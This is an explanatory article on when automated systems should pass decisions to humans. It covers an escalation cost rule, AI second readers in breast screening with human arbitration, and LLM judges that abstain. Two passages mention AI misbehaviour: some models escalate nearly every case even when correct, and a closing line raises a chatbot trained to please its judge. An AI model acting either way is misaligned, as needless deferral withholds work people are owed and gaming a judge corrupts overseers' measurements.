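# When an automated system must call in a human: reviewer disagreement, irreversible actions and changes to its mandate

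## What escalation is and how to reason about when it pays

Many automated systems decide most cases alone and pass a few to a person. In a mail-sorting machine, for example, software reads the address from a photograph of each envelope, and the machine drops the envelope into the bin for its delivery route. When the software cannot make out the handwriting, a clerk reads the image and types in the address. The machine's owner has to decide how small a share of the post clerks should see, weighing the expense of having them read addresses the software already had right against the letters that go astray when they see too few. Similarly, the textbook chapter *Automation* points out that semi-autonomous cars can drive parts of a route and may need to hand control to the driver for the rest.

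The sorting machine is a small *automated oversight loop*, a process in which software proposes a decision, other software or people review it, and the decision then goes ahead, changes or stops. A *reviewer* is any person or model that judges a proposed decision, before or after it takes effect, such as the clerk or a second program that reads the same address independently. A *disagreement* occurs when two reviewers reach different verdicts on the same envelope, and *arbitration* is a further review that settles it. *Escalation* means passing the decision out of the automated process to a person with authority over it, so a third program that breaks a tie arbitrates without escalating. A *trigger* is the condition that causes an escalation, in this case an illegible address.

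The machine also has a *mandate*, which consists of its task, limits, permissions and the standard by which its owner judges success. "Send each envelope to the route that serves the written address" is a mandate, and sorting one envelope is a decision under it. An instruction from the owner to start returning letters with too little postage is a *mandate revision*. The distinction matters because a person can check every envelope and never consider whether the machine should be returning letters.

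### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when nothing happens until that person approves it. A person *on the loop* watches the system and can stop it, but the system goes ahead unless they do. A person *out of the loop* does neither, and learns of the decision afterwards, if at all.

Engineers have used finer gradations since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank set out a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, so the human is in the loop. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, so the human is on the loop. At level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

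A system that escalates moves between these levels. The sorting machine runs near the top of the scale when an envelope is legible and drops to level 5 or below when it isn't, and the trigger determines when it drops. The choice of trigger therefore matters more here than the label on the whole system, since "there is a human in the loop" describes both a machine that refers one envelope in ten to a person and one that refers one in a million.

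A known weakness of putting a person on the loop is that they have the power to stop a bad decision but may not be looking when it comes. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which automation had left operators with a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. Escalation is one way to address this because it shows operators which cases to look at, though it can work no better than the trigger that selects those cases.

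### The decision rule

Whether an escalation is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the proposed decision is wrong. The *error cost* W is the loss if a wrong decision goes ahead. The *review cost* R is the time, money and delay that one human review takes. The *catch rate* h is the share of escalated wrong decisions that the reviewer stops.

Without a review, the expected loss on a case is p × W. With a review, the owner pays R for certain and still loses W whenever the decision was wrong and the reviewer missed it, which happens with probability p × (1 − h). The expected loss is then R + p × (1 − h) × W. Subtract this from p × W, and escalation pays when

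p × h × W > R

or, put as a threshold on the chance of error, when p is greater than R / (h × W). The table works this out for a review that costs $5.

| Error cost W | Catch rate h | Escalate when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 (perfect reviewer) | 5% |
| $10,000 | 1 (perfect reviewer) | 0.05% |
| $100 | 0.5 | 10% |

Whether reviews pay for themselves depends partly on h, the share of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose 1,000 decisions each have an 8% chance of being wrong, an error costs $100 and a review costs $5. Reviewing them all costs $5,000. A perfect reviewer stops about 80 errors and saves about $8,000, so the reviews pay for themselves. A reviewer who catches half the errors saves only about $4,000, so the owner would do better to skip the reviews. At these costs, a reviewer who catches fewer than one error in twenty isn't worth $5 even when the decision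 is certain to be wrong.

That makes h an empirical matter, and the studies of coding agents discussed later try to measure it. It can also change with workload. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in a person's scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. Suppose a clerk catches 90% of errors on a quiet day and 40% on a day with ten times as many requests. At $100 an error, the threshold rises from about 5.6% to 12.5%. Each extra escalation then costs more than R, because it also lowers the value of all the others in the queue. Escalating more often as a precaution can therefore make a system less safe.

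The inequality assumes that the reviewer never blocks a correct decision, but real reviewers do. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity*, an essay on human-AI teams in the US Army, notes that a commander can accept an automated analysis and find the computer's estimate mistaken, or reject it and find that his or her own judgment leads to unexpected casualties. The catch rate already covers wrongful acceptance. To cover wrongful rejection, let f be the share of correct decisions that the reviewer blocks and B the loss from each. Escalation is then worthwhile when p × h × W is greater than R + (1 − p) × f × B. With the $5 review, a perfect catch rate and a $100 error, a reviewer who wrongly blocks 2% of correct decisions, at a loss of $100 each, raises the threshold from 5% to about 6.9%. This increase is modest, but it grows when blocking a correct decision does more harm,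 for instance when the reviewer mistakenly withholds an urgent treatment that the system proposed.

### Chow's reject rule

The version with a perfect reviewer goes back to work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory and assigned weights to errors, rejections (where the machine declines to name a character) and correct readings. Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution and stated the simple case, in which a wrong reading incurs a loss, a rejection a smaller loss and a correct reading none. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave the optimum rule for rejecting, now named after him, and a general relation between how often a system rejects and how often it errs.

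In its modern form, the rule assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a loss of c to a rejection. The system works out a probability for each possible answer. If it gives the most likely answer, its expected loss is 1 minus that answer's probability. If it rejects, its loss is c. So it should reject whenever the highest probability is at or below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two possible answers with c at 0.2. The system should answer only when one of them has a probability above 0.8. It only needs to know whether a probability is above that threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

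If c = R / W, Chow's rule becomes the inequality above with h = 1. A $5 review and a $100 error give c = 0.05, so the system acts alone only when it is more than 95% sure. Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to each rejection but doesn't include what the reviewer then does with the case, which the catch rate h accounts for.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field that grew out of this work, adds that when there are two possible answers, a rejection must cost less than half as much as an error to be worthwhile. A coin toss is wrong only half the time, so above that limit guessing has a lower expected cost than asking. The survey also notes that researchers usually hold the rejection cost constant, although in practice it may vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rule with a cost that depends on the case.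 Escalation needs this form because one system may handle some cases where an error costs $100 and others where it costs $10,000, and a single confidence threshold will be wrong for at least one of them.

Chow's rule needs true probabilities, but a deployed system has only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. Hendrickx and colleagues likewise advise against applying the rule directly to confidence scores estimated from data.

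In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the same rule to large language models. A model should escalate when its estimated chance of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. They also prove that any systematic bias in the estimate adds to the expected cost. For example, a model that should act only when it is at least 95% likely to be right, but overestimates that chance by five percentage points, will act when the chance is only 90%. Its chance of error is then 10%, twice the 5% its owner meant to allow.

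DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight small or open-weight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, hotel cancellations and the moderation of Wikipedia comments. With each case, they gave the model the accuracy of a simple statistical predictor for cases of that type, to use as p. They then calculated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so the fitted line had Llama and Mixtral escalating most cases even at perfect accuracy. The models weren't told how bad an error would be, so no single threshold was correct, but an owner who swapped one model for another would have changed the escalation policy without meaning to.

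Telling the smallest Qwen model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation raised its share of right choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. It reached 78.8% when it also reasoned at length before choosing. Fine-tuning on worked examples of the calculation brought it to essentially 100%, including on a dataset it had not trained on. When the experimenters removed the accuracy figure, the fine-tuned model fell to about 84% and made up its own figures. So a model can learn to apply the inequality, but knowing p is difficult, and triggers are largely ways of coping with that difficulty.

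### How the three triggers enter the rule

Reviewer disagreement, irreversible actions and changes to the mandate each affect a different part of the inequality. The mapping below is a way to compare eight rather different cases, and does not come from any of the works discussed so far.

**Disagreement is evidence about p.** Hendrickx and colleagues explain that designers treat strong disagreement among models judging the same case as a sign that the case lies in an ambiguous region and the system should reject it. Suppose a system errs on 4% of its cases, its two reviewers disagree on 10% of them, and half of all the errors fall among those disagreements. The chance of error is 20% where the reviewers disagree and about 2.2% where they agree. If the owner's threshold for calling in a person is a 5% chance of error, the trigger correctly escalates the disagreements and lets the rest through.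 At a threshold of 0.05%, the agreed cases also need a person, but the trigger misses all of them. Agreement lowers p by a limited amount, and by less when the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

Not every disagreement is worth a person's time. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the review of conference papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, had language models score all ten, and asked which aspects a human should judge as well. They calculated the value of asking a human by multiplying how much the human judgment varies in ways the model's score does not predict by how much that variation matters to the final result. If a model scores every paper one point too high, it disagrees with the human every time, but subtracting a point corrects the error without the human's help. On data from up to 3,408 submissions, asking about three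 well-chosen aspects predicted the reviewers' average score almost as well as asking about all ten, while choosing aspects by disagreement did substantially worse. The experiment used old reviews, from which a language model had extracted the "human" judgments, and it selected questions within a paper, whereas an escalation trigger selects whole cases. Neither limitation affects the point about constant bias.

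**Irreversibility raises W.** An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with far more effort or money than preventing them would take. If the sorting machine sends a letter to the wrong town, the result is a few days' delay and a second trip, but if it shreds the letter, the loss is whatever the letter was worth. W has no upper limit of the kind a reversible action has, which is what the repair takes plus the harm done in the meantime. Reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is too late, so the person has to come in before it happens.

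A high W also makes it hard to check whether p is below the threshold. If an error costs $10,000, the threshold is one in 2,000. An owner who checks 2,000 past decisions from a system that errs at exactly that rate has about a 37% chance of finding no errors, so a clean record would not show whether the system was above or below the threshold. This is a good reason to write the trigger as a list of actions that always need approval, regardless of the system's confidence. Such a list is only a stand-in for W, though, because some irreversible actions, such as shredding junk mail, do no harm.

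**A mandate revision changes what counts as an error.** The sorting machine may have years of records showing that it reads addresses correctly, but those records don't show how often it will misjudge postage, or how much harm it does to send back a letter that should have gone through. The old p and W describe a different task, so an owner who reuses them in the inequality is using meaningless numbers.

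In the literature on rejection, the closest idea to a mandate revision is novelty. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data, which can appear when conditions change, and they note that many common classifiers cannot detect the unfamiliar ones. A mandate revision can be even harder to detect because the inputs may not change. The same envelopes come down the belt the day after the owner issues the postage instruction, so a detector that monitors only envelopes will miss the revision. Two reviewers who have both received the instruction may also agree completely on how to carry it out. The instruction itself therefore has to trigger escalation to someone with authority over the mandate.

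A review tends to be worth its cost when the system's instructions are revised, because one revision governs every later decision. If a mistaken instruction would affect 50,000 letters before anyone noticed, at $1 each, the error would cost $50,000. A $500 review certain to catch the mistake is then worth paying for if the chance of a mistake is above 1%. A $5 check by the clerk is never worth it for a single letter, because an error there costs only $1.

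## Breast screening: when two readers disagree

Breast screening aims to find cancers before they cause symptoms, when treatment is more likely to succeed. In the UK, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Two people examine each woman's images and decide whether to recall her for further tests or send her a normal result. This arrangement predates AI, so there are records of how disagreement works as a trigger when both reviewers are human. Researchers have also measured what happens when a model replaces one of them.

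### How double reading works

The first reader, usually a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, looks at the new images and any from earlier rounds, and records either a normal result or a recall with a reason. The second reader then does the same. If both record a normal result, the woman returns to routine screening. If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. In England, the guidance *Breast screening*, last updated in 2024, makes double reading mandatory but leaves much of the rest of the process to local services.

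Services differ in whether the second reader knows what the first one decided. The national software can hide the first opinion, but the paperwork may still reveal it. A second reader who has seen the first opinion is not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Some services arbitrate only disagreements, while others also arbitrate recalls that both readers agreed on, usually because the service is recalling too many healthy women.

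Two English units described the effect of arbitrating recalls that both readers had agreed on in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). In Gateshead, the recall rate among women attending for the first time fell from 7.1% in 2018–19 to 4.6% in 2021–22, after the change. In Plymouth, it fell from 12.4% in 2016–17 to 8.4% in 2021–22. Neither unit found fewer cancers. The Gateshead team cautions that the national target for recalls fell at the same time, so its readers may simply have become more reluctant to recall women.

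The usual measures of a screening decision are *sensitivity*, the share of women with cancer who are recalled, and *specificity*, the share of women without cancer who are sent home. Arbitrators see only cases that somebody has flagged. They can send a flagged woman home, but they can't recall a woman whom both readers cleared. According to the English guidance, arbitration can therefore raise specificity but never sensitivity.

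Most disputed cases turn out to be harmless. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) audited two screening rounds in Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire, where a third reader settled 5,635 disagreements between human readers. The third reader recalled 1,519 of the women, and 128 of them had cancer, or one for every 44 arbitrations. These cancers made up 3.6% of all the cancers in the audit, and 61% of them measured 15 millimetres or less, compared with 48% of the cancers on which both readers had agreed.

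An arbitrator can therefore be wrong to dismiss something that only one reader saw. The introduction to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies of *interval cancers*, which are found between a normal screening result and the next appointment. Both studies found more of these cancers among women whose cases a consensus meeting had dismissed than among women whom both readers had cleared. The readers' disagreement was a sign of higher risk, and some of that information was lost when the meeting dismissed the case.

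### Replacing the second reader with a model

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of replacing the second reader with a model. The team, which included researchers from Google, ran a Google model on mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS centres in London. The model cannot handle breast implants or examinations without exactly four images. After these and a few other exclusions, 45,602 women remained.

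The researchers worked out two decisions for each woman. In the *human arm*, they used the first and second readers' original opinions. In the *AI arm*, they kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader's with the model's. Whenever the opinions in either arm met the centre's rule for arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 examined the case afresh and decided together whether to recall the woman. They saw the current and earlier images and the written opinions. In the AI arm, they also saw boxes the model had drawn around suspicious areas. The researchers then compared the decisions with the cancers diagnosed in the 39 months after each mammogram. The screening had taken place years earlier, so the arbitrators' decisions did not affect anyone's care.

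In the AI arm, arbitration is also an escalation, and the model triggered many more of these reviews than a human second reader had.

| | Human arm | AI arm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 (arbitrates disagreements only) | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
| Centre 2 (arbitrates every recall by either reader) | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |

The increase was much smaller at centre 2, partly because its rule already sent 11.3% of women to arbitration, compared with 3.9% at centre 1. The same model in the same role more than doubled the arbitration work at centre 1 and added about a fifth at centre 2.

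But the model removed half of the ordinary readings, or 46% once the researchers allowed for the women whose images it couldn't process. They estimated that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that ratio directly to the published counts gives a saving of about 34%. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) separately evaluated the same model at five screening services and, using the same ratio, estimated a saving of 32%. On Warren and colleagues' counts, the model would save time unless one arbitration took as long as about 25 ordinary readings. The work does shift towards more senior staff, though, because some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate.

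The number of disagreements also depends on the model's threshold, and a threshold that suited old images may not suit new ones. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran the model at two services without letting it influence any decision, using thresholds set on older data. It marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the thresholds, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In live use, many of the extra recalls would have become disagreements for people to settle. A service that plans for a certain number of arbitrations would have to watch for this kind of drift.

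### What arbitration did to accuracy

Before arbitration, if a recall by either reader counts as a recall, the AI arm had a sensitivity of 65.4% and a specificity of 88.2%. After arbitration, its sensitivity was 49.2% and its specificity 96.8%. The human arm's final figures were almost the same, at 48.0% and 96.5%. Warren and colleagues set out to show that the AI arm was no more than five percentage points worse than the human arm on either measure, and it easily met that standard.

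The researchers calculated the 49.2% sensitivity from all cancers diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, including interval cancers and those found at the next screening round, three years later. Many of these later cancers may have been invisible or barely visible on the earlier images, so the figure doesn't mean that the programme misses half of all visible cancers. Counting them made it possible to test whether the model would have found some cancers earlier than the human readers did. Among cancers that the original screening had found, the AI arm's sensitivity was 92.3%.

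The next table converts the published percentages into numbers of women with cancer. "Flagged" means at least one of the two readers in that arm marked the woman for recall, and "recalled" means she was still on the recall list after arbitration.

| When doctors found the cancer | All | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
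| Between screenings | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

The model's main attraction was that it helped flag more of the cancers that doctors had diagnosed only later. Before arbitration, the process flagged 124 of these with the model as second reader, compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21, so the lead shrank from 73 cancers to 10. Leaving out arbitration can therefore be misleading. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, which stopped before this step, the model raised cancer detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall. When people arbitrated in Warren and colleagues' study, the detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

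Arbitration was still valuable because it cut the number of healthy women recalled in the AI arm from about 5,300 to about 1,400. But it also dismissed 117 women with cancer whom the model or the first reader had flagged, roughly one for every 33 healthy women spared a recall. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and the escalation inequality involves the same question for wrongly blocked decisions. It also depends on how many of the 117 cancers the clinic would have found after a recall, which nobody can know from old images.

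The table also shows that the trigger missed 250 of the 723 cancers in the AI arm. Neither the first reader nor the model flagged them, so no arbitrator saw them. All but three were interval or next-round cancers, and most were probably undetectable at the time. According to the introduction to the same paper on concordant and discordant interpretations, reviewers who know that a cancer followed can see 20–25% of interval cancers on earlier mammograms. The first reader and the model made the same error on those of the 250 that were visible.

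### The cancers that arbitrators dismissed

Of the 117 dismissed cancers in the AI arm, the model had flagged 93. The original screening had found 13 of these, 28 were interval cancers, and the next round found the other 52. Warren and colleagues checked whether the model had marked the right place, but they had no record of the cancer's location for nine of the women. The other 84 divided as follows.

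| What the model had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the 36 cases with only wrong marks, the arbitrators had good reason to disagree with the model, because it had marked healthy tissue. A recall might have led to a diagnosis by luck, if the clinic had examined the rest of the breast closely enough. In at least 44 cases, however, the model had marked the cancer correctly, and two experienced readers looked at the mark and decided not to recall the woman. The disagreement trigger had correctly sent these cases for human review, but the reviewers made the wrong decision.

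The arbitrators' task was difficult. Of the 8,732 cases they reviewed across both arms, 8,148 involved women without cancer, so a pair who dismissed every case would have been right 93% of the time. They also had many reasons to doubt the model. They correctly overruled it in 73.8% of the arbitrated cases where it had recalled a woman without cancer. They saw its boxes but no score, so they could not tell a confident flag from a marginal one. The 93 overruled cancer cases averaged 1.27 misplaced boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. A reader who finds nothing suspicious in one box may well take the next one less seriously.

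Earlier mammograms may have contributed too. The model uses only the current images, whereas the arbitrators could compare them with previous ones and might dismiss a spot that hadn't changed in three years. They had earlier images for 75.3% of the 93 cases, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. But when earlier images were available, the arbitrators said the images had changed their decision about as often in the overruled cases (65.7%) as in the arm's other arbitrations (60.0%). Earlier mammograms therefore probably explain only part of the loss.

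Inexperience with the model is another possibility. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI for this work before, and the group trained with a 10-minute video and 100 practice cases, followed by a short pilot. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 21 who replied said they "somewhat trusted" the model, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, small calcium deposits that are often harmless.

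Arbitrators also overrule human readers who are right. In the human arm, they dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the two centres had found at the time, even though they had the same images and the original readers' notes. Those women had originally been recalled, either by arbitrators or under the rule then in use. So some of the loss in both arms comes from arbitration itself, because the outcome of a borderline case can depend on who arbitrates.

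Warren and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as displaying the model's confidence in each box, letting it compare images with earlier ones, and giving readers feedback on which of its flags turned out to be cancer. They also raise the possibility of recalling a woman without arbitration when the model is very confident. That would stop arbitrators from overruling some correct flags, but it would take the person out of the decision in those cases. The study tested none of these changes.

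### Do readers treat a model's opinion differently?

The arbitrators in London always knew which opinion was the model's, so the study can't show whether they would have treated the same opinion differently if it had come from a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a commercial model or one of five radiologists read each case first. Four other radiologists then read every case with the first reader's marks visible, and could accept the marks, dismiss them or add their own. The second reader's decision was final, so in effect they arbitrated every case, not only the disputed ones. The experimenters randomly varied whether the first reader was the model or a person, and whether they told the second reader which it was.

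On its own, the model had a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 71.5%. The radiologists who read first averaged 84.3% and 84.5%, so the model found about as many cancers but raised many more false alarms. After the second reading, the results were as follows. (The paper's abstract presents the model-first row as though it described the model alone.)

| First reader | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
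|---|---|---|
| Model | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 90.7% | 83.6% |

The second readers removed many of the model's false alarms, but the final decisions were still worse than when a radiologist had read first, mainly because the second readers had more errors to correct. When Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from the model. Most of that advantage came from the second readers' willingness to dismiss the model's false alarms.

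The second readers corrected errors more often when they knew who had read first (19.1% of cases) than when they did not (13.6%). These percentages include cases in which the first reader made no error, so they understate the share of errors that the second readers caught. The paper's full counts, which cover both kinds of first reader, allow a better estimate. The second readers dismissed 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms (49%) and found the cancer in 20 of the 52 cases in which the first readers had missed it (38%). Overall, the second readers caught about 48% of the errors, well short of the 100% assumed in the simplest version of the inequality.

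The second readers also dismissed 13 correct cancer flags, all from the model. This seems to be a smaller version of the London result. The readers knew the flag's source in seven cases and didn't in six, so distrust of AI probably doesn't explain all the dismissals, although the numbers are too small to rule that out. The cancers were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the model's many false alarms may have overloaded the readers, or that its boxes were too large or too small to direct attention to the right spot.

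On this evidence, disclosing the source seems worthwhile, since it led to more corrections without a clear rise in wrongful dismissals. The effect may not be the same size in ordinary screening. More than a third of the women in the experiment had cancer, compared with the researchers' estimate of about 0.6% in a screening population, and readers who expect to find cancer may look harder. The second readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

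### Adding a third reader

A clinic can keep both human readers and use a model to trigger reviews as well. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tried this with 15,356 women in a German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the model's result. A case went to a consensus meeting of the two readers and a programme director if either reader flagged it or the model gave it the highest of its ten risk scores.

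With the model included, the meeting reviewed 2,264 cases instead of 1,403, recalled 838 women instead of 689, and found 115 cancers instead of 105. Each additional cancer took about 86 more case reviews and 15 more recalls. Nine of the ten additional cancers were invasive, all nine of a type the researchers describe as lower-risk. The model missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative, which is a good reason not to let a negative result from the model overrule a radiologist who flags a case.

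Lehnen and colleagues could not measure how many correct flags the meeting dismissed. They counted a woman as free of cancer if the meeting recommended no further tests, and didn't follow her to see whether cancer appeared later. The ten additional cancers are a real gain, but the study would have missed any losses like those Warren and colleagues found.

### Assigning readers by risk

In all these arrangements, people spend time on a case because a reviewer has flagged it. MASAI, a Swedish trial, instead used a model to decide beforehand how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The model scored every examination for cancer risk, and those with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist, while those with high scores went to two. About 90% of examinations needed only one reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The radiologists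 also saw the areas that the model had marked as suspicious.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this arrangement or standard double reading without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers over about two years, since a method that finds fewer cancers at screening tends to leave more to emerge afterwards.

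| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, and a 44% reduction in reading work. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the statistical uncertainty runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore supports the claim it was designed to test, that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate by 20% or more, but it doesn't show that the rate fell. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

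A risk score estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer, not how likely a single radiologist is to misread her mammogram. A cancer that the model scores as low-risk gets one reader when it needs two. In the German study, which used essentially the same software as MASAI, one of the triple-negative cancers scored 2 out of 10, and only one of the two radiologists spotted it. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read that woman's mammogram, and her diagnosis would have depended on which one it was. MASAI's overall results suggest that such cases are rare enough for the gains elsewhere to make up for them.

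MASAI's results look better than those from London, but the two studies cannot establish that risk is a better trigger than disagreement. MASAI compared risk-based reading with ordinary double reading, and had no group in which a model replaced the second reader and people arbitrated the disagreements. Its radiologists also saw the model's marks, so some of the increase in sensitivity may have come from the marks rather than from how the trial allocated readers. They were deciding about real patients, whereas the London arbitrators knew their decisions would have no consequences.

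The sensitivity figures aren't directly comparable either, because Warren and colleagues' 49.2% includes cancers found at the next screening round and MASAI's 80.5% does not. Excluding those cancers raises the London AI arm's figure to about 69%, but the studies still differ in the women's ages, the interval between screenings and the software. A fair comparison would use one model in one population and randomly assign women either to risk-based reading or to reading by a human and a model, with disagreements sent to arbitration. The two triggers can also work together, as in MASAI, where the two radiologists who read a high-risk mammogram could still disagree about it.

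## Language models as reviewers: what their disagreement reveals

In breast screening, a later diagnosis often shows which reader was right. Companies now use language models to review work that may never get such a check, such as a chatbot's reply or a summary of a long document. When two of these reviewers disagree, the split vote alone doesn't show whether one of them made a mistake or the question is one on which sensible people differ.

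### How a model judges another model's work

In the usual method, called *LLM-as-a-judge* (LLM stands for large language model), a developer gives a model a prompt containing the work and instructions for judging it. The developer may include a question and two answers and ask the model to pick the better one, or include a single answer and a scoring guide. Developers use this method because a model can review far more work than people can read. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), for example, starts from the problem of comparing a million pairs of outputs.

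A developer can also put several models on a panel. Suppose three models each give a yes-or-no verdict, each is wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors are independent. They split in 27% of cases. If the majority decides, no person is needed and the verdict is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If a person reviews every split instead, the only errors that no person sees are those all three models make, which occur in 0.1% of cases. In one split out of ten, the lone dissenter is right and a majority vote would overrule it, much as the arbitrators in London dismissed some correct flags.

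A developer can also get a split from a single model by asking it the same question several times, changing the order of the answers or the examples in the prompt, and treating a change of verdict as a disagreement. This is easier to arrange than a panel, but a mistake the model makes every time will look like agreement.

### The method of "Trust or Escalate"

Jung and colleagues designed a system that keeps a model's verdict on two answers only when the majority of the human annotators who compared them would probably agree. The owner sets a target, such as 90% agreement, and the system works out which verdicts to keep.

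It first needs an estimate of how likely people are to agree with each verdict. The two obvious estimates, the probability the model assigns to its verdict and the confidence it states when asked, were both much too high. On AlpacaEval, a collection of chatbot answers, people agreed with GPT-4-turbo 72% of the time, and the model's confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average.

The researchers replaced these measures with *simulated annotators*. They showed the model five past judgments by one human annotator and had it predict that annotator's next judgment. They repeated this with examples from four other annotators and averaged the five sets of probabilities. When the simulated annotators disagree, the average falls towards 50% and the verdict counts as uncertain. With this method, the average gap between confidence and actual agreement fell to 9.5 points.

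Imitating particular people may not be the main reason this works. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers gave the example judgments random labels, with a gap of only 11.3 points. Perhaps varying the prompt is enough to expose verdicts that depend on its details. Real judgments helped more on a second dataset of summaries, where the gap was 7.9 points with random labels and 3.9 with real ones.

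The second step sets the confidence threshold, using about 500 cases that people have already judged. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and gradually lowers it. At each level, it counts how often the model disagreed with people on the cases above the threshold, then calculates the highest true rate of disagreement that is plausible given that count. It stops before this rate exceeds the owner's limit.

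The disagreement rate measured in the sample must be well below the limit to allow for sampling luck. Suppose the limit is 10% disagreement, the owner accepts a 10% chance that the calibration will mislead, and 100 cases clear the threshold. The model may then disagree with people on at most five of them. Six would be too many, because a model with a true disagreement rate of 10% would disagree on six or fewer about 12% of the time, which is more than the risk the owner accepts.

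In the third step, the system tries a cheap model first and passes the case to a stronger one only if the cheap model's confidence is below its threshold. The experiments used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. If the last model's confidence is also below its threshold, the system abstains. Jung and colleagues call the move to a stronger model escalation, but no person is involved until the system abstains.

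The researchers tested the method on 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test cases. On the summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the system judged 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of trials. Simply accepting every judgment in which GPT-4's confidence was above 90% covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of trials. On real conversations with chatbots, where GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time, the system judged 63.2% of cases and met an 85% target in 91% of trials. At that rate, people would have to judge about 368,000 of every million comparisons. The method works with any model, but these coverage figures apply only to the models tested, which are now old.

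### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average over all the verdicts that the system keeps. Suppose it keeps 100 verdicts, of which 80 have a 3% chance of being wrong and 20 have a 38% chance. The average is 10%, so the set meets a 90% target. But if a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, a person should review any verdict with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, which includes all 20. The average gives little protection to an owner who has a few cases where errors are very expensive among many where they are cheap. That owner would have to calibrate separately on the expensive cases.

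The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of difference by calibrating the system on the outputs of some chatbots and testing it on the outputs of others. The system still met its target in about nine trials out of ten, although at a 90% target it judged only 31.8% of cases. They did not test a change in the type of question or a chatbot trained to please the judge.

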